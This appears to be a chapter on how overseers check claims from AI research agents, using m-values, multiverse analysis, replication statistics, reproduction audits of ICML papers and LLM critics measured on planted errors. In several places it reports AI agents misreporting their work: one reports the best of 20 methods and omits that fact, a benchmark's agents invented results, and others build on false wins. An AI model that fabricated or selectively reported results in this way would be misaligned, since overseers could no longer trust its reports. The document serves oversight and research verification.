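Miao and colleagues regard the excess of small m-values as consistent with substantial selective reporting by the human teams. The excess could also mean that people and agents choose methods differently. About a fifth of the human analyses used a type of model that the agents never tried. Each team submitted 21 analyses on average, and analyses from the same team tend to be similar, so four teams with unusual methods could have produced the whole excess over 5%, which is about 76 analyses. Miao and colleagues' significance test treats all the analyses as independent, which is the mistake the agent made with its 200 prompts.

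An m-value also depends on how often the sampled agents choose each path, so it can change even when the data and the report stay the same. Suppose that 20% of the sycophancy analyses with lenient grading instructions show a drop of at least 10 points, but only 1% of those with strict instructions do. If agents choose the lenient instructions 10% of the time, the m-value is 0.06. If they choose them half the time, it is 0.21.

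The sample's dependence on a particular model may be less of a problem. When the researchers rebuilt the sample with agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4, the new m-values put the human analyses in nearly the same order as the original ones, with a correlation of 0.93. But two models can share a tendency to make choices that a good statistician would avoid.

This is the most serious objection, because the unusual analysis may be the right one. Many agents might treat the 200 prompts as unrelated, as the original agent did. An analysis that compared whole templates would then be unusual, and its z might have a small m-value, even though the variance between templates shows that it is the better analysis. A small m-value is a good reason to ask why the agent made its choices. If the agent has a convincing answer that doesn't depend on the result, the overseer should accept the analysis.

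### 150 agents and one stock market

Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, tested whether agents could settle such disagreements among themselves. They gave 150 agents ten years of trading data for a fund that tracks the American stock market and asked each to estimate six yearly trends. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran 100 of the agents and Claude Opus 4.6 ran the other 50. The experiment took about 25 hours and cost $1,558.

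Most of the disagreement came from a few choices. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it rose 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell 4.6%. This choice explained 95% of the variation in the answers about volume. The agents' choices also varied with the underlying model. To measure market efficiency, 87% of the Sonnet agents used one family of measures and all the Opus agents used another.

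The agents then received written reviews from other AI agents and revised their work. Although 42% of them changed a measure, their answers remained about as spread out as before.

Each agent then saw the five highest-rated reports. Among agents whose measures converged, the spread of estimates fell by 80–99%. Gao and Xiao attribute this largely to imitation. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, while 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars, with no analytical reason for either move. If agents agree after reading one another's work, an overseer should not count their results as independent evidence.

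The experiment also shows that a sample of agents can miss a method that many people use. All 150 agents fitted a straight-line trend. In an earlier study of similar questions, 58% of the human teams instead calculated relative changes, which no agent tried. The wording of the instructions may explain part of this difference, but more agents of the same kind would mostly have fitted straight lines too.

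### Listing the choices before estimating

Gao and Xiao therefore developed a different method, agentic multiverse analysis, in which agents list the possible choices instead of each making their own. It divides the work among several agents so that none of them checks its own work:

1. One agent reproduces the published result from the original data and code.
2. Another lists every choice in the analysis and the options for each.
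3. A third rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid. A valid option has to suit the research question, be statistically sound and not duplicate another. This agent also decides how to test for significance, before anyone has seen an estimate.
4. A fourth runs the combinations that the third agent selected.
5. A fifth checks the code, and nobody may use the results until the agents have fixed every serious fault.

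Further agents compare the results with what the paper says about its own choices and write the report.

Gao and Xiao applied this to ten published studies from a leading management journal. The agents listed 1,857 options and rated 281 of them invalid. They then ran 1,755 analyses, which cost a median of $56 per study. For each study, Gao and Xiao report how many analyses gave an effect in the published direction and how many of those were significant. The table shows six of the studies, which they identify only by letter.

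| Study | Published direction | Also significant | What mattered most |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 30% | How the authors defined the outcome |
| C | 95% | 3% | Whether the standard errors allowed for clustering |
| E | 22% | 0% | Whether places already affected by a change served as comparisons |
| F, main result | 100% | 67% | The mathematical form of the treatment variable |
| H | 77% | 0% | Which significance test to use |
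| J | 93% | 47% | Whether the effect appeared before its supposed cause |

Study C had the same fault as the sycophancy report. It calculated standard errors as if smaller units were independent, although the treatment applied to whole regions. Allowing for this raised the p-value of its main result from below 0.001 to 0.15, while the estimated effect stayed about the same size. In five of the ten studies, the data did not support an assurance that the published text gave about an analytical choice.

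The share of analyses that agree with a conclusion is no substitute for checking whether they have a common flaw. In Study J, 91 of the 192 analyses supported the published conclusion, but 90 of those 91 also found an "effect" in data from before the action that was supposed to have caused it. The comparison that did well on this test gave an estimate close to zero.

A low share also needs careful interpretation, because a small study may have too little data to reach significance in any analysis. Gao and Xiao chose some of the ten studies deliberately, so the results do not show how often published research is fragile. Nobody yet knows the method's false-alarm rate.

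The m-value gives more weight to analyses that more agents choose, whereas a list counts each combination of choices once, however few agents would have thought of it. The m-value measures how unusual one report is, while the list shows whether the conclusion holds up and which choice would overturn it. An overseer deciding whether to believe a claim will usually find the list more useful because it identifies a specific choice that a person can examine.

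Another advantage of the list is that Gao and Xiao's third agent approves or rejects options before any estimate exists, so it cannot favour the ones that give a welcome answer. Miao and colleagues' agents, by contrast, chose what to try after seeing the results of earlier rounds.

The results still depend heavily on the model's judgement. When a model from OpenAI repeated the whole process on the same ten studies, it reached the same overall verdict on six. In study H, it used a different significance test, and the share of analyses supporting the conclusion rose from 0% to 38%. In another study, it left an adjustment for existing trends off its list, and the share rose from 10% to 46%. Gao and Xiao recommend combining lists from several models, which would help fill in missing options but would not settle which test is right.

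For the sycophancy result, an overseer might list two ways of handling refusals, three sets of grading instructions and two saved versions of the trained model, which gives 12 combinations. The overseer would leave out a standard error that treats the prompts as unrelated, because the check on the templates has already ruled it out.

Even if all 12 analyses show a drop, the method could still be useless, because they all use answers from the best-performing of 20 methods. The overseer has to include the other 19 methods in the list or correct for them separately.

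## Rerunning the work and repeating it on new data

To find out whether the agent's winning method was merely the luckiest of 20, somebody has to train the model again and collect new answers. Reanalyzing the original 200 answers can't settle the question. People often call this retraining and retesting "reproducing" the result, but they also use the word for two weaker tests, and an overseer who confuses them may choose the wrong one.

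### Three different tests

A reproduction, in the strict sense, reruns the agent's code on the agent's data. A rebuild applies new code, written from the report's description of the method, to the same data. A replication tests the claim on new data or with new training runs.

| Test | What stays the same | What it can reveal | What it will miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Code and data | Missing files, unrecorded settings, numbers that the code doesn't produce | Bugs, bad data, luck |
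| Rebuild | Data and described method | Bugs, choices that the report left out | Bad data, luck, flaws in the method itself |
| Replication | The claim | Luck, selective reporting, effects limited to the original data | Flaws that the new study repeats, such as a biased grader |

If the overseer reruns the agent's counting script on its saved grades, the total should again be exactly 60 sycophantic answers. A matching total is only weak evidence that the count is right, because a script with a bug will repeat the bug. Retraining the model with the same seed should give nearly the same model, but graphics processors don't always add numbers in the same order, and the small differences this causes can grow over a long run.

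A rebuild works best when whoever does it doesn't know the original results. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for social science that extracts the methods from a paper and passes them to agents that never see the original code, the results or the paper. A program then compares the agents' output with the original results cell by cell. An agent that knew those results could keep adjusting the ambiguous steps until its output matched them.

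Suppose a rebuild of the sycophancy analysis gives 36% instead of 30%. Either program may have a bug, or the report may have left out a choice the agent made, such as how to count refusals. Comparing how the two programs classified individual answers will usually show the cause.

### The ICML audits

In July 2026 SAI, a company co-founded by the computer scientist Chenhao Tan, published an attempt by AI agents to reproduce the 168 papers chosen for talks at that year's International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). These were the top 0.7% of nearly 24,000 submissions. The agents downloaded each paper's code, models and data, ran the experiments and compared the results with the paper's claims. *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that 104 of the papers had released code and that SAI completed 105 reproductions. The agents confirmed more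 than 40% of the claims in 34 papers, and more than 80% in eight.

Another news report, *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026), gives the same counts of 34 and eight, but out of the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims. It describes the other 58 as impossible to reproduce, which is too strong, because a paper fell into that group if the agents confirmed 40% of its claims or fewer, even if they never managed to test the rest. The median paper scored 28–30%, but 机器之心 reports that the median rose to 42–50% once SAI left out experiments that its agents didn't run, stopped early or lacked the hardware for. So the limits of the audit explain a good part of the shortfall.

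The usual causes of failure were code that wouldn't run, missing files, incomplete instructions, broken dependencies (other software the code needs) and results that didn't match the paper. Four papers relied on models that have since gone offline, so nobody can repeat those experiments, whether or not the claims are true. One paper's main claimed advantage was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the released model had 6.31% of them trained. Another paper included a table of scores from a judge model, but its code contained neither that model nor a script to compute the table.

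Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, ran a much larger audit as a public contest. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that 1,221 people with coding agents produced 6,816 logbooks on 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers, and 266 papers reproduced fully. The judge found at least one false or contested claim in 23%. Many of the remaining cases were inconclusive because files were missing or the agents had tested the claim only on a small scale.

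These verdicts mix the different tests. Hugging Face's *Reproducing ICML 2026*, the guide for the agents, set the goal of covering every paper at the conference, including those without code, where someone would have to rebuild it. The contest rules (Hugging Face, 2026) also let an agent replace a paper's commercial language model with a similar open one and still claim a full reproduction, unless the model was the paper's own contribution. Using a different model makes the test closer to a replication.

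Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers. In a comment on a post by ProCreations, who came second in the contest, another user counted 405 claims that the judge had marked as verified in one logbook and false in another. One was a corollary covering values of a parameter α up to and including 2/3. ProCreations tested α = 2/3 at 60 widths and found that the corollary failed. Another participant tested four values between 0.1 and 0.5 at three widths, confirmed the corollary, and attributed a miss at 0.66 to slow convergence. The judge had graded each logbook on its own evidence. But a general claim is false if it fails in any case it covers, so the test at the boundary was much more severe, and an overseer should give it more weight.

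### Failure, error and fraud

A failed reproduction shows only that one attempt failed, so somebody has to find the mistake before concluding that the paper contains an error. Abid lists mistakes found in the contest, including a flawed theorem about robustness, a loss function (the quantity that training minimises) that differed between the theory and the code, and an evaluation distorted by padding, the filler that makes texts equally long. Several authors confirmed the findings and began corrections. But some of the supposed refutations were wrong, so a claim of error needs checking too.

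In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues looked for mistakes directly, using agents to compare the text of 100 papers from another leading conference with the code behind them. Of these papers, 87 had released code, and only 8% had code that the agents could find for every result they traced. The agents raised 609 discrepancies, mostly incomplete code or mismatches between a paper's description and its program. Eleven researchers reviewed 120 of the findings and judged 1.7% to be incorrect and another 8.3% trivial. This false alarm rate is low, but it doesn't show how many mistakes the agents missed.

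Fraud also requires intent, so none of these counts is a fraud rate. The parameter count of 0.77% could be a lie, a mistake, or a correct figure for a different model than the one the researchers uploaded. Reading an agent's log can help determine which, as it did for the invented results in *MLR-Bench*.

### How agents misread noise

A claim can be false even if its result reproduces perfectly, because the original result may have been luck. Agents are often poor at judging whether it was. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' comments on their own experiments with the results logged in two benchmarks. In one, the speedrun, agents tried to break a record for training a language model quickly. In the other, Chip-Bench, they improved hardware designs that a hidden grader scored.

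| The agent's reading of its result | Really an improvement: speedrun | Really an improvement: Chip-Bench | A later experiment built on it: speedrun | A later experiment built on it: Chip-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | 16% | 29% | 91% | 52% |
| No improvement | 1% | 20% | 20% | 60% |
| No verdict | 3% | 31% | 33% | 51% |

Shi and colleagues counted an improvement as real only if it beat the best result so far in that run. This is a strict standard, because an agent may call a result an improvement when it beats only the previous attempt. Even so, on Chip-Bench, the results that agents called improvements were no more likely to be real improvements than the results they didn't comment on.

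On the speedrun, the verdicts were somewhat informative, but rerunning the same configuration changed the result more than most changes to the configuration did. The agents built 194 of their 324 follow-up experiments (60%) on a win that wasn't real. A false win early in a project can therefore misdirect much of the work after it, even if the agent reports every later number correctly.

The remedy is to measure the noise before looking for improvements. If repeated runs of an unchanged baseline have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between two of those runs has a standard deviation of √2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.7. About one pair in 20 will differ by more than 1.4 points, so a 1-point gain from one run of each version is weak evidence of an improvement.

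A small test set adds its own noise. Suppose an agent saves money by comparing two versions of a model on 50 questions from a test of 541. The versions disagree on ten questions, and the new one is right on seven of those, which looks like a gain of 8 points. If neither version is better, a split at least that uneven turns up about a third of the time. The standard error of the gain is roughly

√(0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.063

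or 6.3 points, where 0.2 is the share of questions on which the versions disagree. On all 541 questions it would be 1.9 points. If the gain disappears on the full test, the 50 questions were probably just a lucky sample.

Agents also perform differently from one attempt to the next. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 36 research tasks, three times each, and scored the solutions from 0 to 1. The gap between the best and worst models was 0.237 on their average scores but only 0.122 on their best of three. Weaker models could often find a good solution, but less reliably, so one impressive result is poor evidence of what an agent will do next time.

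### Why effects shrink when someone repeats the study

Psychologists learned how much luck can enter published results when the Open Science Collaboration, a group of 270 researchers, repeated 100 studies from three journals. The replications, published in 2015, produced statistically significant results 36% of the time, compared with 97% for the original studies, and their effects were on average about half as large.

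Selection on significance produces this shrinkage even when every researcher is honest. Let δ be the true effect divided by the standard error. A study's estimate, measured in the same units, is z, which varies around δ with a standard deviation of 1. If journals publish only results with z above 1.96, the average published estimate is

E[z | z > 1.96] = δ + φ(1.96 − δ) / (1 − Φ(1.96 − δ))

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a given value. The second term is always positive, so published estimates are too large on average. Nobody filters the replication, so its estimate is δ on average.

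| True effect, in standard errors | Average published estimate | Share of the published effect that is real | Chance that a replication of the same size is significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3 | 0% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 40% | 17% |
| 2 | 2.8 | 72% | 52% |
| 3 | 3.3 | 92% | 85% |

Real effects can thus fail to replicate, particularly when the original study was small. The averages from psychology don't show which effects were real. Replicated effects would average half the published size if every true effect were half as large as published, or if half the published effects were accurate and the rest didn't exist. Critics also argued that some replications had changed the materials or the kind of participants, so a different result didn't necessarily count against the original.

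A research agent can apply the filter within a single project. The agent in the example reported the best of its 20 methods, so even if that method works, the overseer should expect a drop of less than 10 points on a second try.

### Five new runs of the example claim

The overseer trains the model five more times with new seeds and has someone write 20 new templates for each run. Each trained model answers its fresh prompts, and so does the original model, as a baseline. The rate of sycophancy falls by 4, 11, 1, 7 and 2 percentage points. The mean is 5, and the squared distances from the mean add up to 66, so

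standard deviation = √(66 / 4) ≈ 4.1

standard error = 4.1 / √5 ≈ 1.8

95% interval = 5 ± 2.78 × 1.8, or about 0 to 10

The multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because five results give only a rough estimate of how much the runs vary. With 1.96, the interval would be 1.4 to 8.6 and look more convincing than it should.

Whether this replication succeeded depends on the standard. Sycophancy fell in all five runs, but the p-value is 0.051, so the replication narrowly failed by the usual threshold. The agent's original figure of 10 points lies at the edge of the interval. The most sensible conclusion is that the method probably reduces sycophancy, with a best estimate of 5 points, but that the true effect could be too small to matter. The overseer shouldn't average in the original 10 points, because the agent selected that result for being large.

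The calculation requires the five results to be independent, so each run has its own templates. But the overseer can't tell from five results how much of the spread comes from training and how much from the prompts. To separate them, the overseer could score each trained model on a second set of templates and check whether the models that did well the first time do well again.

### How many runs to buy

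If new runs vary as much as these five, the precision of the average depends on their number as follows.

| Number of runs | Margin of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 2 | ± 36 points |
| 3 | ± 10 points |
| 5 | ± 5 points |
| 8 | ± 3.4 points |
| 20 | ± 1.9 points |

Two runs are almost useless for estimating an effect when the noise is unknown in advance, and going from three runs to eight helps far more than going from eight to 20. The overseer would need about eight runs to have an 80% chance of detecting a true drop of 5 points.

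More templates may be a cheaper way to gain precision than more training. Let σ_r be the standard deviation of the method's effect between training runs and σ_t the standard deviation of the before-and-after difference between templates. With n runs and k new templates for each,

variance of the average = σ_r² / n + σ_t² / (n × k)

If a training run costs C and a template costs c, the most efficient number of templates per run is

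k = √(C / c) × σ_t / σ_r

Suppose σ_r is 2 points and σ_t is 16, which gives the example's standard error of 1.8. If a run costs $400 and a template $1, the formula gives 160 templates per run. Using 160 templates instead of 20 would raise the cost of five runs from $2,100 to $2,800 and cut the standard error to 1.1. Spending the extra $700 on more runs with 20 templates each would cut it only to about 1.6.

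The overseer should set the number of runs in advance. Checking the p-value after every run and stopping as soon as it drops below 0.05 produces too many false alarms. Stopping early after poor results doesn't cause that problem, though it may mean abandoning a method that works. So the overseer can plan eight runs, look at the first three, and cancel the rest if none shows a reduction.

Shortening the runs to save money is riskier. Abid describes a case in which counterexamples to a claim appeared only late in an experiment, so short tests missed them. Contest judges gave a small-scale reproduction half the points of a full one. That seems fair, because the smaller test may provide little evidence about the original claim.

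### Which claims to rerun first

Large experiments are too expensive to repeat routinely. SAI estimated from Google Cloud's list prices that the median cost of rerunning one of the ICML papers in full would be about $8,900. Seventeen would cost more than $100,000 each, and the most expensive would cost nearly $2.2 million.

The overseer should therefore start with the tests that need the least compute. Scoring the agent's saved model on new templates requires no training, and it can show that a gain depended on the original prompts. The overseer needs new training runs, which test whether the agent got lucky with its seed, only if the gain persists on the new templates.

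Among the claims that take a lot of compute to check, the best ones to test first are early results that the rest of the project builds on. If the agent chose a training method in its first week based on one run and then spent a month refining it, replicating that first comparison is more useful than replicating any of the refinements.

Whether a replication is worth its price also depends on the decision it informs. Suppose that acting on a false claim would cost $200,000. If the claim has a 30% chance of being false, and a replication would detect this 80% of the time, the replication saves an average of 0.3 × 0.8 × $200,000 = $48,000, which easily justifies spending $10,000. If the chance of a false claim were 2%, the average saving would be $3,200, and the overseer should spend the money elsewhere. The overseer should also spend it elsewhere if resolving the uncertainty wouldn't change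 the decision. If a 5-point reduction in sycophancy is enough to adopt the method, there is no need to buy more runs to learn whether the true figure is 7 or 10.

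## Using a language model as the critic and measuring its error rates

Reruns take too many resources to do for every claim, so the overseer needs a more efficient way to find the claims most likely to be wrong. A critic is a person, program or AI model that looks for faults in a claim. Language models can do this in minutes, but they also report faults that aren't there. *CriticAL* (Li, Vajipey and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that reduces these false objections by turning every objection into a posterior predictive check.

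### How CriticAL works

The user starts with a dataset and a statistical model already fitted to it.

1. A language model reads a description of the dataset, including the column names, and the statistical model written out as a program. It sees neither the data nor the fitted model's predictions.
2. It writes n test statistics as short Python functions. Each one measures a feature that the statistical model may get wrong.
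3. An ordinary program runs a posterior predictive check with each function, using m datasets simulated from the fitted model. This gives n p-values.
4. The program applies the Bonferroni correction by multiplying each p-value by n, and discards every objection whose corrected p-value is above the threshold.
5. The language model explains the remaining objections in plain words for whoever will revise the statistical model.

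Suppose an overseer uses this system on the independence model of the 200 sycophancy answers, and the language model proposes 24 test statistics, including the variance between templates and the largest count for any template. Multiplying by 24 raises the p-value for the variance from 0.00001 to 0.00024, so that objection stands. The p-value for the largest count rises from 0.04 to 0.96, so the program drops that objection.

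The language model never sees the data, so it can't pick a statistic for its striking result, and n is the true number of attempts. But it can overlook things that anyone with the data would notice. On one dataset, the fitted model could predict negative values for a quantity that is never negative, and CriticAL did not give good advice on how to transform the data.

An overseer who copies this method should change two details. The program counts only simulated values that are at least as large as the real one, so a real value that is far too small gets a p-value near 1 and isn't flagged. Doubling the smaller of the two tails fixes this. The program can also produce a p-value of exactly zero, which remains significant after any correction for multiple testing. With 100 simulated datasets and 24 unrelated statistics, a sound model has about a 21% chance that at least one real value exceeds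 all 100 simulated ones. Adding 1 to both the count and the number of simulated datasets before dividing prevents p-values of zero, but the overseer then needs about 2,400 simulated datasets before any of the 24 objections can be significant at 0.01 after correction.

### Tests with a known answer

Li and colleagues first tried the system on invented measurements of radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground. They made radon depend on the uranium level and on whether the measurement came from the basement or the first floor. They also added two irrelevant columns with plausible names, county and soil. The model being criticized included uranium level but not floor.

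CriticAL produced 20 critiques, of which five passed the threshold of 0.01. Four of them correctly identified that radon varied by floor. The fifth correctly noted that the statistical model did not reproduce the range of radon values, but did not explain why. For comparison, the researchers gave a language model the data and asked it to criticise the predictions directly. It recommended generic extensions, and a second language model following this advice often added every available column, including the irrelevant ones. The fifth CriticAL critique had much the same effect, because a reviser has to guess what to change when a correct critique doesn't identify a cause.

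The radon data are a standard teaching example in statistics, so the language model's training data may have included the fact that the floor matters. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the filter works more strongly than the claim that the model would suggest the right fault in unfamiliar data.

A second experiment measured the error rates. In the control cases, the simulated data came from the same model that generated the "real" data, so any objection was a false alarm. In the other cases, the researchers used a model with a known defect, such as a normal distribution for data with much heavier tails. The experiment included three cases of each kind, with 20 fresh datasets per case, and CriticAL proposed 24 statistics each time.

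The false-alarm rate stayed close to the chosen threshold. At every false-alarm rate, CriticAL found more of the real defects than a fixed pair of statistics, the mean and variance. This is a weak comparison because fitting a normal distribution already matches both. For the heavy-tailed data, CriticAL proposed kurtosis, which measures how much of the data lies far from the centre. Sixty control datasets are too few to reliably distinguish a 5% false-alarm rate from a 10% one, so an overseer who wants a precise figure would need several hundred.

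On real datasets, CriticAL often proposed statistics that compare subgroups, such as the spread of radon values in basements and on first floors. These comparisons revealed misfits that the same statistic missed when calculated for the whole dataset. Comparing templates in the sycophancy data is the same kind of check. When a language model revised the statistical models in response to CriticAL's criticisms, the new version beat the original by more than two standard errors on 82% of the datasets. However, Li and colleagues counted only the best revision for each dataset, so some of that improvement may come from having many attempts.

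### The critic in auto-psych

In June 2026, *auto-psych* put an adapted version of this critic inside a system that also runs experiments on people. The system studied which sequences of coin flips seem more random to people. They tend to find HTTHHHTH more random than HTHTHTHT, although a fair coin is equally likely to produce either.

In each round, one agent designs an experiment and recruits participants online. A program fits the competing theories to their answers, and the critic proposes eight statistics on which the best theory might fail. Another agent, the theorist, sees only the statistics that differ significantly from the simulations and uses them to propose new theories. In each of three series of experiments, which had three rounds of 40 participants, the system found a theory that fitted better than all four it had started with from the literature, though in one series only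 slightly. When the researchers removed the whole loop of criticism and revision, the system became worse at recovering known theories from simulated answers, but this doesn't isolate the critic's contribution because it also removed the theorist's revisions.

The system tests eight statistics at a threshold of 0.05 without correcting for the number of tests. If the tests were independent and calibrated, a correct theory would receive at least one false objection 34% of the time. A false objection does little harm here, because it only prompts the theorist to propose a new theory, which must still fit the data better than the old one. An overseer who rejects reports because of such objections would need to correct the threshold.

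### Which objections a computation can settle

In both systems, a language model suggests possible faults and a computation tests whether they are there. Language models are good at coming up with possible faults but much less reliable at judging whether they are real. This approach works only if someone can work out what the data would look like if the claim were true. In the sycophancy report, how feasible that is varies from claim to claim.

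| Claim | A fault the critic might suggest | What settles it |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 answers are unrelated | Answers from the same template resemble each other | Simulated datasets |
| The 10-point drop isn't luck | The agent picked the best of 20 methods | Simulations that include the search |
| The rate after training was 30% | The figure belongs to another run | The result files |
| The method works on prompts in general | It fails when users give their profession | New prompts of that kind |
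| The model now checks what users say | It has only become more disagreeable | A new experiment in which some users are right |
| The grader measures sycophancy | It counts politeness as flattery | People who reread the answers |

Simulation is enough to check the claims in the first two rows. A program such as the deterministic number checker can often settle those in the third. The fourth and fifth rows require new data, and the last requires human judgement, so for those claims the critic's output is only a list of suggestions.

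A counterexample to a theorem is another kind of objection that is easy to test, because anyone can check whether it meets the theorem's conditions and violates its conclusion.

A computation can test only for faults that somebody has thought of. *FinVerBench* (2026) includes a program that checks 15 fixed relationships in companies' financial statements, such as whether the parts of a total add up. It never raised a false alarm, but even at its most sensitive setting it missed 47% of the planted errors, because they broke relationships that were not among the 15. A language model can extend such a list for each new report, but the overseer still needs to know how often the model identifies the right fault, which a p-value doesn't measure.

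### Measuring a critic with planted errors

The overseer can measure a critic's detection rate by planting errors in reports and counting how many the critic finds. In the sycophancy report, for example, the overseer might replace a rate with one from a losing method, or delete a sentence about the number of methods tried. The overseer should also submit unaltered copies, because a critic that objected to everything would find every planted error.

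*Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses a careful version of this design on papers in astrophysics and machine learning. Each paper appears as one clean copy and three copies with four errors each. The errors are of four types (general reasoning, mathematics, numbers and citations) and three levels (subtle, clear and blatant), and each combination occurs once across the three copies. The researchers spread the 12 errors out because a paper containing all of them would look nothing like an ordinary one.

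The way an error is planted can make it easier to detect. If somebody changes a number in the text but not in the table, the critic only has to find the mismatch. An altered figure may also have more decimal places than the figures around it, so *FinVerBench* includes a version with all figures rounded. In the sycophancy report, a convincing planted error would appear in the text, the tables and the result file, with a p-value recalculated to match.

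Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate of the detection rate. A critic that finds 45 of 50 planted errors has a measured detection rate of 90%, with a 95% interval from about 79% to 96%. If it raises no false alarms on 50 clean reports, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 6%.

Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had used AI to write 1,000 economics papers evaluating public policies, far more than they could check by hand. To find out whether AI could check the papers instead, they drew up a list of error types called the Classification of Research Errors and Defects (CRED) and tested how many errors of those types various AI systems detected (*Verifying the Verifiers*, 2026).

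When each paper contained one error, the first reasoning models, from early 2025, detected about 30% of the errors. The best models detected five in six by February 2026, and Codex 5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, detected 99% in July 2026. The lowest price for detecting half the errors fell about 90-fold in a year.

The 99% figure has no matching false-alarm rate. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott had an expert judge whether objections were valid only for an earlier model, Codex 5.5, which had the highest detection rate when they chose it. Combining one model's detection rate with another's precision would be a mistake, because a newer model may find more errors partly by objecting more often.

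They also tested 18 configurations on papers with two errors, and detection got worse. Most reports by agents probably resemble these papers more than the single-error ones, since most of the agents' papers that failed the integrity gate in *Into the Unknown* had missed more than one question. An overseer can partly compensate by correcting whatever the critic finds and then running the critic again, since a report that had two errors may now have only one.

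Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also found the critics' stated confidence too poorly calibrated to show when a paper needed no human review. The benchmark covers only error types on the CRED list, so a detection rate of 99% doesn't show how often a critic would notice other types of error.

A test in psychology gave lower figures. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to frontier models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together the systems found 93, so they often missed different errors. The seven that none of them found were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. Omissions also matter when checking research agents. The report on the sycophancy result leaves out the most damaging fact about it, that the method was the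 best of 20. A critic can find this fact in the log, but has to ask for it if it reads only the report.

Human reviews are not a gold standard, because reviewers can miss many errors. *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях* (Гоменюк, 2026) reports on a study of 14 types of methodological error in clinical papers. Human reviewers had found about 27% of the errors, while the averages for 15 language models ranged from 53% to 99%. Two other language models used a fixed answer key to judge whether each review had found the errors.

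### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones, because somebody could easily think of them and they haven't had to survive the author's own checks. If a language model plants the errors, they may also be the kind that language models easily notice. *FLAWS* (2025) had language models insert errors that invalidated a paper's claims, and its designers had to work to keep those errors from being trivial to spot. GPT-5, the best of five models, identified 39% of them when allowed ten guesses per paper.

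Some researchers have tested critics on natural errors instead. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) collected 91 errors serious enough to lead to a published correction or retraction. The best model found 21% of them, and only about 6% of its objections matched a known error. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) used errors in mathematics papers that the authors later corrected. Its critics missed about 40% of these errors, even with eight runs pooled.

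| Test | Date | Errors | Best detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CRED, by Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott | Early 2025 | Planted, economics | About 30% |
| *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* | 2025 | Natural | 21% |
| *FLAWS* | November 2025 | Planted | 39% |
| CRED | February 2026 | Planted, economics | About 83% |
| *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* | May 2026 | Natural, mathematics | About 60% |
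| CRED | July 2026 | Planted, economics | 99% |
| Litvak | November 2026 | Planted, psychology | 71% |

Critics have clearly improved at finding both planted and natural errors. At similar dates, natural errors seem somewhat harder to find, but the tests also differ in field and scoring, so we can't tell from the table how much harder. The gap between 99% and 71% among planted errors shows that the choice of errors matters at least as much as the date.

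A small study by the economist Alexis Akira Toda is less encouraging. According to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *How well does current AI find errors in economics papers?* (2026), Toda asked several AI models to check four published papers in economic theory, each with an error that Toda had helped to identify or correct. None of the models located a true error without substantial human guidance. Four papers are too few to estimate a detection rate, and the models Toda used in June are no longer the best. However, the papers' authors and the journals' reviewers had also missed these errors.

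An overseer can correct for the mix of errors if they know how often each type occurs. Suppose a critic detects 95% of wrong numbers and 40% of omissions. On a test with equal numbers of each, its detection rate is about 68%. If 80% of the errors in real reports are omissions, the rate falls to

0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 40% = 51%

The best source for this mix is the agent's own past reports. Whenever someone finds a genuine error in one, the overseer can save the uncorrected version and use it to test later critics. After a year, a busy project might have enough of these reports to replace many of those with planted errors.

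### False alarms

Suppose a research agent submits 1,000 claims, of which 100 are wrong, and a critic flags 90% of the wrong claims and 10% of the sound ones. The critic then flags 90 wrong claims and 90 of the 900 sound ones. Half of its flags are mistaken, even though it classifies 90% of each kind of claim correctly.

If w is the share of claims that are wrong, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then the share of flags that are correct is

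w × d / (w × d + (1 − w) × f)

| Wrong claims in 1,000 | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 10% | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 100 | 99% | 10% | 99 | 90 | 52% |
| 100 | 90% | 1% | 90 | 9 | 91% |
| 10 | 90% | 10% | 9 | 99 | 8% |

Raising the detection rate from 90% to 99% hardly makes a flag more reliable, but cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% makes it much more reliable. The last row shows that a critic's flags become less trustworthy as the research gets better, even if the critic doesn't change.

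The critic in the first row is still useful. Only ten of the 820 claims it doesn't flag are wrong, an error rate of 1.2%, compared with 10% for all 1,000 claims. If a person needs half an hour to check a claim, checking the 180 flagged claims takes 90 hours, while checking all 1,000 takes 500. Rejecting every flagged claim without checking it would be a mistake.

Using two critics changes the balance between catching errors and flagging sound claims. If their mistakes were unrelated, the claims flagged by both would include 81 wrong ones and nine sound ones, which is 90% precision, but 19 errors would escape. The claims flagged by either would include 99 wrong ones and 171 sound ones. Litvak's pooled total of 93 errors out of 100 also counted errors flagged by either critic, but Litvak did not measure false positives, so the number of mistaken objections is unknown.

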